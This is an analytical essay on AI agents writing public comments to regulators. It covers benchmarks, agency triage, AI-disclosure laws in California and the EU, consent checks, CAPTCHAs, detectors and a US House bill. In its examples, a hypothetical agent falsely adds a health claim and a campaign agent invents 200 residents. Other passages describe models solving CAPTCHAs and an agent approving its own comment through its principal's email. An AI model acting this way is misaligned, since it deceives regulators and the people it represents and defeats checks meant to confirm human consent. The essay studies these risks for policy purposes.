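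A good proposal mainly showed ability, while a letter to a regulator shows how much its writer cares, so the comparison with public comments is inexact. But in either setting, readers can discount text that takes little effort to produce, and sincere writers are then discounted too. A freelancer who has read the advertisement closely may look no different from one who generated a proposal automatically. The resident who spends half an hour explaining her wiring could have the same problem.

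### People for whom writing costs more

Effort was never a fair measure of how much people care, because taking part takes more effort for some people than for others. Suppose the 100,000 all care equally, but writing to the regulator takes $5 worth of effort for half of them and $20 worth for the other half, because they work long hours or find it hard to write in English. The $5 half sends about 4,100 comments, and the $20 half sends about two comments. An official who judged concern by the number of comments would conclude that the fee hardly mattered to half of the people it affected.

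AI help should narrow that gap by making writing easier for everyone. *Whose voice counts?* (Arsenault and Kreps, 2026) tested this with a survey experiment in which people wrote mock comments on a policy proposal, some with a language model's help and some without. People at every level of education said the model made writing easier, but their self-reported understanding of the policy did not improve. The paper reports that education remained the strongest predictor of understanding. Reviewers gave higher marks to the comments written with AI help, whatever the writer's education.

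Arsenault and Kreps suggest that this could help less-educated people write comments that meet officials' standard for being taken seriously. That follows if the standard is fixed. But the model did not help any educational group more than the others, so if busy staff give most of their attention to the best comments, less-educated writers would get roughly as much attention as before. Still, some people who would otherwise have given up might now send a comment.

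In these results, ratings rose while understanding stayed the same, so a well-argued comment now gives officials weaker evidence that its writer understands the proposal. An agency that wants to know whether a commenter would really have to rewire a house may have to ask the commenter or look for details a model could not have supplied.

### What a model writes without a person's help

In that experiment, a person worked with the model on each comment. An agent delegated this task may have much less guidance, perhaps only an instruction to object. A benchmark published in November 2026 gives some idea of what such an agent would write.

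For *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments on the work of 44 US federal agencies between 2016 and 2026. About 30% of the comments showed specialised knowledge, as did nearly one in ten of those from individuals, which is more expertise than critics of the process tend to expect. For their benchmark, they took 558 dockets and asked five AI models how each proposed rule should change. Two of the five also did the scoring. Llama-3.3-70B broke the answers into specific claims, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether any real commenter on the same docket had made each claim.

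Only 18–30% of the models' claims matched a human one. The models came much closer on style, so their comments sounded like public comments but made different points. The contrast is clear in the claims of one model, GPT-5-mini:

| Share of claims that | GPT-5-mini | Human commenters |
|---|---|---|
| concern procedure | 60.3% | 15.7% |
| argue from values | 4.5% | 26.6% |
| draw on experience | 0.8% | 5.8% |
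| ask the agency to modify the proposal | 85.9% | 43.8% |

The models also opposed a proposal outright in only about 5% of claims, compared with 30% for people. A resident who tells her agent to object to the heater fee might therefore be recorded as asking for a clearer definition of "heater" instead.

Where a model and a person addressed the same point, most of the models agreed most often with government bodies or industry, and least often with labour unions. One model agreed with unions only 26% of the time. When told to write as a union, a model changed its position but still argued mostly about procedure and cost, whereas three-quarters of real union claims concern safety. Giving GPT-5 a few relevant facts from comments on other rules helped more, raising the share of its claims that matched a human one from 18% to 25%. Spangher and colleagues conclude that the models lacked information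 more than they lacked instructions.

A claim that no commenter made can still be useful, for example if it points out a drafting error that everyone missed. The newest model tested was GPT-5, which was more than a year old when the benchmark came out, and newer models may do better. But even a much better model would have no information about the resident's wiring unless she mentioned it. For an agency that wants evidence, the most valuable part of the half-hour may have been the few minutes she spent working out how the fee would affect her house. She can still do that part herself and leave the rest to an agent.

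### If comments are not votes

A regulator could reply that comments are not votes. If the 97,500 comments contain 200 distinct arguments and the agency can find them all, it loses nothing when comments no longer show how much effort people made.

In 2021, ACUS mostly treated floods of comments as something for agencies to manage. The report it commissioned, *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* by Balla and colleagues, treats organised mass campaigns, falsely attributed comments and computer-generated comments as separate problems. In the article that grew out of the report, Balla and colleagues add that the technology behind the floods could also help agencies analyse them.

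According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Management of Public Comments in a Digital Age* (2021), the recommendation that ACUS adopted covers tools such as reCAPTCHA, which tests whether a website visitor is human, and software that finds duplicate comments. It also encourages agencies to say more directly which kinds of comment would help them. Next TV's *FCC Gets Federal Direction on Handling Bogus, Mass Comments* reports a further suggestion that agencies should welcome identical comments as one comment with many signatures.

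Joint comments would suit agents well. If 90,000 of the principals in the example hold the same view, their agents could add 90,000 names to one text that takes five minutes to read. The agency would keep the near-census and avoid most of the 8,100 hours. A test that only humans can pass would be less precise, since it would turn away an agent with a clear mandate as well as a script using stolen names.

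Comments that agents write individually are harder to manage than form letters. *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others* (Kim, Janssen and colleagues, 2026) started with 9,438 comments from two recent federal dockets and set aside 6,923 as near-duplicates. If agents word every comment differently, software has to group comments by argument rather than by wording.

Spangher and colleagues count at least seven federal agencies that already report using AI tools to help analyse comments. Kim and colleagues describe one such tool, the Justice Department's Docketscope, which looks for duplicates and computer-generated text, groups comments by topic and picks out substantive arguments. Schneier on Security's *AI Could Shore Up Democracy* proposes that AI also group comments by argument and single out those that fit no group. Those comments are the most likely to contain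 something the agency has not considered.

In the example, staff might read ten comments from each of 200 groups, plus the 1% of comments that fit no group. That is about 3,000 comments, which would take 250 hours to read. This is over four times the work that the 670 letters required, but about 3% of the 8,100 hours.

This depends on the software sorting and summarising fairly, and the evidence so far is mixed. Kim and colleagues gave eight AI models 182 real comments, changing only the name and occupation of the supposed writer, and collected more than 106,000 summaries. Race had no consistent effect and gender had none. But when a comment was attributed to a "street vendor" instead of a "financial analyst", the summary kept about 1% less of the original meaning on their measure, and its language was about 0.7 of a school grade simpler. Adding spelling and grammar mistakes made almost no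 difference. These effects are small, and they come from general-purpose models with a one-line instruction, not from the agencies' own tools. But they suggest that a person's occupation can affect how software passes on their argument, which would violate the principle that only arguments count.

Leaving out unusual views would do more damage. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* warns that AI summaries of large public consultations can underrepresent minority perspectives, and that the order in which a model receives the contributions can bias the result. An agency that misses the one comment about old wiring might write a worse rule, and might also lose in court. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* favours using AI on large dockets, but would require agencies to keep a file on each system's purpose, testing and changes, so that courts and others could check it. It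 notes that revising the national standard for fine-particle pollution meant processing 700,000 comments. Nobody could check by hand whether software had summarised all of those fairly, but people could check a sample.

### Where numbers still matter

The reply is strongest for technical rules at federal agencies. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reports that 115 former EPA regulators surveyed valued comments with data and technical recommendations, and that other research has found mass campaigns have little measurable influence on final rules. DOCKET also contains evidence that content matters. Spangher and colleagues matched comments to new provisions that agencies had added to final rules, and found that 26% of the matched comments contained wording the agency took up directly.

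But Tran and colleagues also cite research showing that agencies respond to the number of comments as well as their content. When a rule depends on values, such as how much households should pay for cleaner air, Mendelson's argument for considering public preferences still applies. An article from the Center for Progressive Reform, a US think tank, presents the waves of comments on net neutrality and power plants as evidence of "the public's hunger to participate in government". Cheap agents would weaken that evidence, since 97,500 comments would show very little public desire to participate if each cost only 5 cents.

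Another danger is dismissing real people. In 2021 the advocacy group Free Press worried that the draft ACUS recommendation might disparage genuine mass comments as disruptive, even though the draft tried to distinguish them from fake ones. A form letter records a real preference if the sender agrees with it, and so does a delegated comment if the agent reports its principal's view correctly.

The reply hardly works for elected officials such as legislators and elected board members. They have good reason to ask how many voters object to a proposal and how strongly, because those voters may act on their objections at the next election. The South Coast board could have sorted 20,000 emails into a dozen arguments and still not known how many residents stood behind them.

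Kreps and Kriner suggest that legislators rely more on district polls and town meetings. A poll shows how many people hold each view better than a pile of agent-written comments does, because the pollster chooses whom to ask and nobody can add extra identities by sending more messages. Polls are weaker at measuring intensity, since saying "strongly oppose" takes no effort. Going to a meeting still takes an evening, so attendance remains evidence of how much people care, though it favours people who can get the evening off. Limiting how many comments each person may submit could also protect the count, but would not restore the lost information about how much each person cares.

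## When must an agent say it is an AI?

Labeling a comment as written by an AI can stop an official from assuming that someone spent half an hour on it, though it doesn't make comments take as much effort to write as they once did. The European Union now requires developers to build agents that tell the people they deal with that they are AI, unless this is obvious. California's best-known law on the subject is much narrower and appears not to cover comments to government agencies.

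### Four facts an agent could disclose

An agent's most basic disclosure is that it is an AI. Suppose a member of a home-repair forum reads a post about spending three weeks without heat while an electrician rewired the house. If she knows an AI wrote it, she can ask where the story came from before relying on it in her own plans.

An agent could also name its principal. If a comment on the heater fee names the resident behind it, the regulator's staff can check that she lives in the area and ask her what wiring she has.

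Whether a person approved the message is a separate fact. In the earlier example, the resident's agent falsely added that she had asthma. If the agent discloses in the comment that she has not read it, staff know to ask her before relying on that claim.

Finally, it matters who paid for the messages. A board member who learns that a gas company funded 20,000 emails can treat them as part of the company's campaign and look elsewhere for evidence of what residents think. In the South Coast case, nobody has said publicly who paid, and an "AI-generated" label on every email would not have shown who did.

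Most AI disclosure laws require only the first of these facts.

### California's bot law

California passed SB 1001 in 2018, and it has applied since July 2019. Its main provision, *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, forbids some deceptive uses of bots but exempts anyone who clearly and conspicuously discloses that the bot is a bot. *Section 17940* defines a bot as an automated online account whose posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person".

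A violation must meet every condition in the first column below. The other columns apply them to two comments on the heater fee, one from the resident's agent and one from a campaign that invents its commenters:

| Condition | Resident's agent objects in her name | Campaign's bot poses as 200 invented residents |
|---|---|---|
| The account is a bot | Doubtful if the agent uses her ordinary email account | Probably met |
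| It communicates online with a person in California | Met if the regulator's staff are there | Met if the regulator's staff are there |
| Its user intends to mislead that person about its artificial identity | Doubtful, since she may not have thought about it | Met |
| The purpose is to deceive that person knowingly about the message's content | Not met if the objection is honest | Probably met, since the residents and their homes are fictional |
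| The aim is to encourage a sale or influence a vote in an election | Not met | Not met |

The last condition seems to exclude both comments. The South Coast board voted on its heater rules, but a board's vote on a rule is not an election. The law also refers to a purchase or sale "in a commercial transaction". The board was not buying anything, though a lawyer might argue that the campaign's real aim was to keep selling gas heaters. If the fee were put on a ballot and the same bot wrote to voters, the law could apply.

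The condition about content leaves another gap. A bot could pose as a neighbour, recommend a heater and describe it accurately, and arguably stay within the law because it lied only about being human.

Enforcement also looks weak. *Siri, Who Are You* (2018), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, points out that SB 1001 gives private citizens no right to sue and does not mention penalties. It suggests that the state's attorney general could use California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. According to an article from ABTL (2019), an association of business trial lawyers, a legislative committee expected enforcement to cost the state's justice department tens of thousands of dollars, less than one full-time attorney. There seem to have been no public enforcement actions since. An earlier version of the bill, described in the California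 Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001* (2018), would have required platforms to let users report bots, respond quickly to the reports and send regular figures to the attorney general. The final law imposed no duties on platforms.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have closed most of these gaps by dropping the conditions about deception, sales and elections and covering any bot that a reasonable person could take for a human. Whoever used the bot would have had to make sure it identified itself on first contact and answered truthfully if asked, or pay $1,000 per violation. Because the bill covered only bots that communicate autonomously, it would probably have applied to the resident's delegated comment but not to a draft she had corrected and sent herself. It passed the Assembly, but a Senate committee held it back in August 2025.

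California acted on comments to agencies in September 2026. The text of SB 1159 that GovBuddy reproduces forbids knowingly using AI to falsely represent that a natural person submitted information to a government agency, but it does not require labels. The campaign with 200 invented residents would break this rule. The resident who asks her agent to object would not, because the law allows people to use agents for their own participation at an ordinary volume. A comment that the agent submits in her name on its own initiative is harder to classify, because the ban covers people who act knowingly and perhaps nobody knew what the agent was doing.

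SB 1159 also lets agencies check for AI with tools that another state law requires large AI developers to offer. These tools may be of little help with written comments, because the Assembly privacy committee's 2026 analysis of the bill describes them as tools for images, audio and video.

### Companions, professionals and shops

Other state laws vary with the kind of conversation. Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025) distinguishes general laws against deceiving consumers from laws for particular uses, such as mental health chatbots and AI companions.

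California's SB 243 is of the second kind. It covers companion chatbots, which simulate an ongoing social relationship. According to PPC Land's *California law requires AI to tell you it's AI*, the operator must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it was human, whether or not the operator meant to deceive. EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* explains that if the operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind them every three hours that it is an AI and suggest a break. The law took effect in January 2026 and, unlike earlier bot laws, lets private individuals sue (The National Law Review, 2026).

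Utah relies more on consumers to ask. Since a 2025 amendment, a business there must disclose that it uses generative AI when a consumer clearly asks, while members of licensed professions must volunteer the information in high-risk conversations. Some AI companies have similar rules for their own models. A duty to disclose when asked works well in a live chat, but an official reading a comment that an agent filed last week has nobody to ask. New Jersey's law is closer to SB 1001. It prohibits undisclosed bots in online commercial transactions and real estate advertising, according to *Undisclosed AI Chatbot Lawsuits*, a marketing page from a law firm called The Lyon Firm.

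### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

Article 50 sets duties for providers, which develop AI systems and offer them under their own names, and for deployers, which use them. Providers must design any system that interacts directly with people so that those people know it is an AI. They must also add machine-readable marks to the text, images, audio and video that their systems generate. Deployers must tell people when they use AI to recognise their emotions or sort them by biometric traits, and they must label deepfakes and some published text.

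The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how Article 50 of the EU's AI Act applies to agents. They say an agent should disclose both that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. If a developer cannot predict whom an agent will meet, the guidelines say the developer should design it to identify itself wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely. Disclosing whom the agent acts for goes beyond Article 50 itself, which requires only that people know they are dealing with an AI. The guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice might read the duty more narrowly.

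If the resident lived in the EU and her agent emailed the regulator, the email would need an AI label. The European Commission gives a very similar example, in which an agent's email has the label at the top. It is less clear whether a web form would need one, because the duty covers systems capable of a two-way exchange, and an agent that only submits a form may not be taking part in such an exchange. If the resident reviews the text properly and sends it herself, no label is necessary, because she is the one communicating with the regulator.

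Providers can skip the disclosure if a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person would find it obvious that they are dealing with an AI. The Commission would limit this exception to cases with "almost no doubt left". A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, but a helpdesk chatbot whose replies customers might take for a person's does not. Providers also can't rely on people generally knowing that chatbots exist. An agent posting fluent comments in a public forum would almost never qualify.

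Deployers must label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, which include politics, public administration and environmental protection. The rule does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The review must cover the substance, including at least a check of the facts, so correcting the spelling is not enough. The name and contact details of whoever is responsible should also be easy to find.

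A comment in a public docket about gas heaters might count as such a text, although it is meant mainly to persuade a regulator, not to inform the public. The resident would still have no duty to label it, because the Act excludes people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional activity. A trade association or a campaign consultant could not rely on that exclusion. When ordinary people use an agent, EU law mostly leaves disclosure to the company that built it.

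All of these duties now apply. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives August 2, 2026 as the starting date. The DPO Centre reports that the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that came into force a few days earlier, gave companies more time to meet the Act's separate requirements for high-risk systems. The amendments delayed only one part of Article 50, giving providers of systems already on the market until December 2 to add machine-readable marks. Companies that break the rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

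The marks do not replace a visible label. People cannot see them, and a mark stored in a file's metadata disappears when someone pastes the text into a comment form.

### The free-speech objection

In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a proposed school tax in Ohio, signing some of them only as "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". The state fined her $100 for leaving out her name and address. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects anonymous political leaflets like hers. Ohio had argued that its rule helped prevent fraud, but the Court noted that the state already had laws against false statements in campaigns.

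This precedent is a serious obstacle to any US law that would make every political agent name its principal. It is less of an obstacle to a label that says only "AI", which leaves the person behind the message anonymous. But Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo argue in *Regulating Bot Speech* (2019) that enforcing even this rule could expose people, because someone accused of running an unlabelled bot may have to prove they are human, and the easiest way is to reveal who they are. Lamo and Calo therefore prefer narrow rules aimed at particular harms.

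Similar worries came up during the debate on SB 1159, and they apply even when no AI is involved. The campaign group Oakland Privacy pointed out that people may comment at California's local government meetings under an alias, and that officials had no clear criteria for deciding which comments came from humans. The First Amendment Coalition feared that an agency could declare a troublesome commenter to be an AI and leave the comment out of the record.

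The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to AB 410, arguing that requiring all bots to identify themselves, instead of only malicious or deceptive ones, served no significant interest and violated the First Amendment. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied in *AB 410* (2025) that courts routinely uphold disclosure requirements, partly because disclosure restricts speech less than the alternatives. The committee also cited a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who suggested that constitutional protection may weaken as an AI makes choices that its human users did not.

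On that reasoning, the comment that the resident drafts with a model but sends herself has the strongest claim to protection, and a comment that an agent makes on its own initiative has the weakest. The committee concedes that some bots follow a person's message so closely that a labelling rule would affect that person's rights. It also quotes the legal scholars Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson, who say that AI programs have no self to express. Their article nevertheless concludes that AI output should generally be protected, because users have rights to speak through these programs and to read what they produce. On either view, a labelling rule is easier to defend than a ban, but US courts have not settled how far a state can go in requiring labels.

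### What readers do with a label

Labelling an agent as an AI is meant to inform people, but it may also bias them against the agent. In an early test published in 2019, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues had about 700 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which betraying the other player gives a higher score in any single round but both players do better if they keep cooperating. The researchers paired each person with either a human or a bot, and told some the truth about their partner and others a lie. Players cooperated more with bots they believed to be human than with real humans. The bots' advantage disappeared when players knew they were facing a bot, and the players' bias persisted over the rounds even though the bots were cooperative.

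Those bots were simple learning programs that chose moves in a game. More recent studies concern text and people who use AI at work. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people consistently trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI. For example, students trusted a professor about 16% less when the professor disclosed using AI for grading. But trust fell further when somebody else exposed the AI use.

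Disclosing AI use can lower a text's ratings even when the text itself has not changed. In *Penalizing Transparency?* (2025), Cheong and colleagues had 1,970 people and several AI models rate the same human-written news article. Both groups gave it lower ratings when a statement said the author had used AI. Without the statement, the models favoured the article when its named author was a woman or a Black person, but that advantage disappeared when the statement was included. Agencies that use AI to sort comments would have reason to hide such labels from the software.

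This penalty harms people who write with AI because of a disability or because English is not their first language. They may need the help most, and a compulsory label would invite readers to take them less seriously. Enforcement could also lead to false accusations against non-native speakers. In 2023, Liang and colleagues found that seven AI detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of English-test essays by non-native speakers as AI-written. Detectors have improved since then, but an agency would still need a very low error rate before accusing anyone.

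The best answer to this objection is to require labels only when nobody has read and approved the message. AB 410 and the EU's guidelines both come close to that rule, which would exempt most people who use AI to express themselves. It would not help someone whose disability makes it hard to review a message. They might have to choose between accepting a label and asking another person to check the message.

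Labels seem to have much less effect on whether an argument persuades. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about policy proposals. They told some participants that an AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages shifted views by an average of 9.74 percentage points. More than 90% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how far people changed their minds.

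A label has a different effect on emotional support. In nine studies with more than 6,000 participants, Rubin and colleagues (2025) found that people rated the same AI-written replies as more empathic and supportive when they thought a human had written them. When a label appears, a member of a support group therefore loses the mistaken belief that another person cared. Undisclosed bots can exploit that belief, as researchers' bots did on Reddit. In a docket, where an argument should count whoever wrote it, a label may make readers trust the resident less without making her point about wiring less persuasive.

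### Honest labels, dishonest silence

Disclosure rules work worst against people who intend to deceive. Suppose a regulator receives 1,000 comments. People wrote 700 themselves, agents wrote 200 for real residents, and a campaign used an agent to write 100 under invented names. Only the residents' agents label their comments as AI-written. If staff set aside every labeled comment, they exclude 200 comments from real residents and keep all 100 fakes, whose share of the comments they read rises from 10% to 12.5%.

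Staff could avoid this by using labels only to decide which claims to check, but campaigns would still be tempted to hide their AI use. If a campaign loses 1 unit of trust by labelling its AI use honestly and 1.5 units by being caught hiding it, hiding it loses less trust on average unless the chance of being caught is above two in three (1 ÷ 1.5). Few agencies could catch that large a share of campaigns. This makes rules for developers attractive, since an agent that identifies itself by default does so even if its user would prefer to keep quiet. A determined campaign can still use software without that default.

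Disclosure is most useful where the harm comes from a false belief about who is speaking. A forum member who knows that an agent wrote a post will not mistake its story for someone's experience, and a regulator who knows the principal's name has someone to question. The regulator must still check that the principal exists and agreed to the message, because an agent could invent 200 residents and claim to write on behalf of each one. Disclosure also does not solve the problem of volume, since the 97,500 agent-written comments in the earlier example would take just as long to read with accurate labels.

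## How can a forum know whom an agent speaks for?

A regulator can find out who wrote a comment without learning whether the person named on it agreed to it, and vice versa. If the resident tells her agent to object to the heater fee and it signs her name, the comment is honest even though she wrote none of it. A campaign worker who types an objection and signs a stranger's name commits fraud without using any AI.

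US agencies have done more about computer-generated comments than about comments submitted under false names. In November 2024 Richard Revesz, who then ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, listed the two as separate problems. Regulations.gov had a test meant to keep out software, and more checks were planned. Agencies shared tips on dealing with false attribution in an informal working group.

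### What the person agreed to

Consent to a message can cover a lot or very little:

| What the person agreed to | Example | What a forum can accept |
|---|---|---|
| The exact text | The resident reads her agent's objection and approves it | The whole comment, including its claims about her house |
| A position on one proposal | "Object to the heater fee for me" | Her opposition, but not the agent's factual claims about her |
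| A general aim | "Keep my heating bills down" | Nothing until the agent has checked with her |
| Contact from marketers | A box she ticked years ago to enter a sweepstake | Nothing |

The text an agent writes for someone can differ a good deal from that person's position. Spangher and colleagues found that AI models' comments tend to be general and to lack the first-hand experience that people draw on, so an objection that an agent writes for the resident may leave out her actual reason. A comment form could record her position separately, with a box for "oppose", and mark the text as the agent's wording. The regulator could then count the resident as an opponent without treating the agent's text as her testimony.

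A general aim is weaker, because it leaves the agent to decide what the person thinks about a proposal she may never have heard of. The resident wants lower bills, but she might accept the fee if it paid for cleaner air or a rebate on electric heaters.

The grade a forum needs also depends on what it collects. A petition signature endorses one text, so the signer should at least have had the chance to read it. In a support group, a first-person post about an illness misleads the other members unless the person it describes has approved every claim.

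A ticked box can show that someone approved the exact text of a letter if it sits beside the full text, on a page that names the regulator. The lead generators of 2017 falsely said that people had agreed to join a campaign, but even a genuine tick on a sweepstake form would have shown only that someone wanted a gift card.

The General Services Administration (GSA) used to give authorised groups a tool for filing comments in bulk on Regulations.gov on behalf of their members, so the agency had to trust each group's records of who had agreed to what. GSA disabled the tool in August 2025, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *GSA Disabled Advocacy Group Comment Tool* (2025). *Regulations.gov Guided Copy/Paste Workflow Now Available* (Frontanes, 2026) describes how one campaign software company adapted. Supporters now click a button to copy a pre-written comment, follow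 a link to Regulations.gov, and paste and submit it themselves.

This change gives the agency better evidence of consent, since each supporter handles the text personally. However, some will paste it without reading it, and an agent could do the pasting. The change also adds work for honest supporters. Public Citizen's *Trump Quietly Removes Public Comment Tool* argues that it makes commenting much harder for individuals and small businesses, but gives no figures.

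GSA removed the question that Marcum and Haddad had used to inflate a docket's count. As a result, an honest association could no longer use that question to state how many members it spoke for, a figure that would have been useful if anyone had checked it.

### Email links

The oldest check is a confirmation email. The site sends a link to the email address given with the comment and holds the comment until someone clicks it. A click shows that whoever filed the comment can read that inbox or has help from someone who can.

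If the FCC had consistently required commenters to confirm by email in 2017, it would have hindered the lead generators, who had lists of names and postal addresses but no access to those people's email accounts. They could still have paired each stolen name with a new inbox. Anyone who owns a web domain can receive mail at any number of addresses on it, so a campaign could confirm 200 invented residents in minutes. Staff might notice that all 200 used the same obscure domain, but a careful campaign would spread the addresses across many domains.

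Most confirmation emails verify only the address. A better one would contain the whole comment, with one button to approve it and another to disown it. If the resident clicked "approve", the regulator would have evidence that she consented to that exact text. But an agent that also manages her email could approve the comment it wrote. A text message or a code sent by post would be harder for the agent to intercept, though slower and more expensive.

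It also matters when a forum checks who sent a comment. The South Coast agency contacted some of the supposed senders only after their emails had arrived, and hardly any replied. If a forum instead holds each comment until the named person confirms it, a doubtful comment stays out when nobody replies. However, some real comments will also be held back because the confirmation requests land in spam folders.

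### CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle, or a check run in the background, meant to let people through and stop software. When Regulations.gov adopted reCAPTCHA, GSA said that only "real people" would be able to use the site, which no CAPTCHA can now guarantee.

*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on ten kinds of CAPTCHA on simulated web pages, where the models had to click and drag as a person would. On uncluttered pages, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90% of the puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74%, GPT-5.4 70%, and the weakest model, Qwen-Max, 9%. Four of the eight solved every puzzle that involved reading distorted text. Claude Opus 4.6 did worst on puzzles that required clicking a set of icons in the right order, solving 55.5% of them.

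Even that would do little to keep agents out of a site that allows retries. If attempts are independent, an agent with a 55.5% success rate gets through within three tries about 91% of the time (1 − 0.445<sup>3</sup>). Models released since the test probably do better.

Agents scored lower when the pages were cluttered, and lower still when a correct answer also needed a plausible record of clicks and drags. Real websites can use such signals, and Song and colleagues did not try to reproduce a commercial bot-detection system, so agents may fail more often outside the laboratory.

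Even a perfect CAPTCHA would only test whether a person is submitting the comment, not whether the person named on it authorised it. It would let through the campaign worker who signs strangers' names and block the agent that the resident sent. The test can help with authorisation if the agent stops at the puzzle and hands it to the resident, because the site can then show her the full comment beside it. If the agent solves the puzzle itself, the site can't use that step to show her the comment.

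### AI-text detectors

A detector estimates how likely it is that a model wrote a text, and the forum flags whatever scores above a cut-off it chooses. Suppose AI wrote 500 of the 10,000 comments in a docket. If the detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the 9,500 human-written comments, it flags 450 AI-written comments and 95 human-written ones. About 17% of the 545 flagged comments are then human-written, and the detector misses 50 AI-written ones.

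The result depends heavily on how common AI text is, which the forum doesn't know in advance:

| Share of comments that AI wrote | AI texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Human share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 52% |
| 5% | 450 | 95 | 17% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 50 | 1% |

The FCC dockets that the Technology Policy Institute examined resemble the case in the top row. The institute's detector classified two of 144 comments as fully AI-generated. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts would, on average, flag one or two of 144 comments even if people had written them all. The institute's detector may well be more accurate, but an agency would need to know its error rate before accusing either commenter.

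The 90% and 1% figures are also unlikely to stay the same. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) summarises earlier research showing that paraphrasing, translation and a change of subject can all make detectors less accurate. A campaign can run its letters through a paraphrasing tool, but a resident who risks being falsely flagged because English is her second language may not know to do the same.

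Detectors are more useful for describing a whole docket than for judging one comment. If an agency knows a detector's detection and false-alarm rates, it can correct for them without accusing any commenter. In the example, the detector flags 5.45% of all comments. Subtracting the 1% false-alarm rate leaves 4.45%, and dividing that by 89% (the 90% detection rate minus the same 1%) gives the true share, 5%. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* describes a related statistical method, which researchers used to estimate that models had substantially modified 6.5–16.9% of the text in AI conference peer reviews soon after ChatGPT came out.

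None of this shows whether the people named on the comments agreed to them. Suppose that of the 500 AI-written comments, 400 came from residents who had authorised them and 100 used strangers' names, as did 300 of the 9,500 human-written comments. If the agency discarded everything the detector flagged, it would throw out about 452 honest comments and 93 fraudulent ones. It would keep the other 307 fraudulent comments, nearly all of them written by people. Emailing each flagged commenter for confirmation would do much less damage, but the agency could send those emails without a detector.

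### Comments to the US tax agency

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) doesn't try to detect AI text. IRS officials said in January 2026 that they had no means of identifying comments people wrote with AI's help, according to *Tax Regulations* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

Government agencies have already received comments written with AI. A 2023 proposal on reporting cryptocurrency and other digital asset transactions has 44,821 posted comments. Some commenters said they had used AI. Others complained that the agency had been "spammed" with AI-written submissions that would make their own concerns harder to hear.

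The IRS has software that finds near-identical comments, but officials had used it on only about five proposed regulations. They told GAO that AI makes duplicates harder to find, because a model words each person's comment differently. They also said the agency must consider and address every unique comment, whether or not AI generated it. If that is right, staff would still have to read the unique AI-generated comments even if software could identify them perfectly.

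GAO recommended that the IRS adopt a policy for identifying, documenting and handling mass comments, including AI-assisted ones. The Treasury Department, which oversees the IRS, refused, saying its existing guidelines reflected long experience and were deliberately flexible. GAO answered that the IRS manual contains no specific guidance on the subject. Officials did say they'd had enough staff to handle the digital asset comments and another large docket, on clean hydrogen, and that neither had much affected the timetable.

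The Treasury has a point about authorship, since the duty to answer an argument doesn't depend on what wrote it. But neither side addresses comments submitted under false names. Staff would benefit from a policy on what to do when someone disowns a comment, even if they never learned which comments AI had written.

### The Comment Integrity and Management Act

The *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (H.R. 9643, 2026), a U.S. House bill from Louisiana Republican Clay Higgins, would require agencies to check whether commenters are human. The House passed an earlier version in May 2024, according to Higgins's office.

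The committee's chairman, James Comer, offered a revised text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026). It would require agencies to verify, when each electronic comment is submitted, whether a human being submitted it, "to the greatest extent possible". Agencies would also have to identify mass comments where practicable and label the public copies. A mass comment is one of many identical, or "substantively identical", comments from different signatories in an organised submission.

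The bill defines a computer-generated comment as one whose substance comes primarily from software, including AI, rather than a human being. It doesn't require labels on these comments. Each agency would have a year to set a policy on how it posts and considers them, following guidance from the White House budget office. Two years after the bill became law, GAO would report on how common they were and how to identify them.

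Applied to the heater fee, as if a federal agency had proposed it, the bill's categories sort comments in an odd way:

| Comment | Did a human submit it? | Computer-generated? | Did the named person agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The resident explains her wiring, a model drafts the comment, and she sends it | Yes | Probably not, since the substance is hers | Yes |
| Her agent writes and files an objection on her instruction | Probably not | Yes | Yes, to the position |
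| A campaign worker pastes in a letter under a stranger's name | Yes | No, if a person wrote the letter | No |

The delegated comment does worst, although the resident wanted it, and the fraud passes. A check at the moment of submission would most naturally look at who or what is using the website, though a lawyer could argue that the resident "submitted" the comment through her agent, as a company does through its attorney.

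The bill doesn't tell agencies to reject a comment that fails. Its safeguard for consideration covers mass comments but doesn't mention computer-generated ones, so an agency could write a policy that sets delegated comments aside. The agency would take a legal risk if one of those comments raised a significant issue that nobody else had mentioned, because the Administrative Procedure Act would still require it to consider relevant material.

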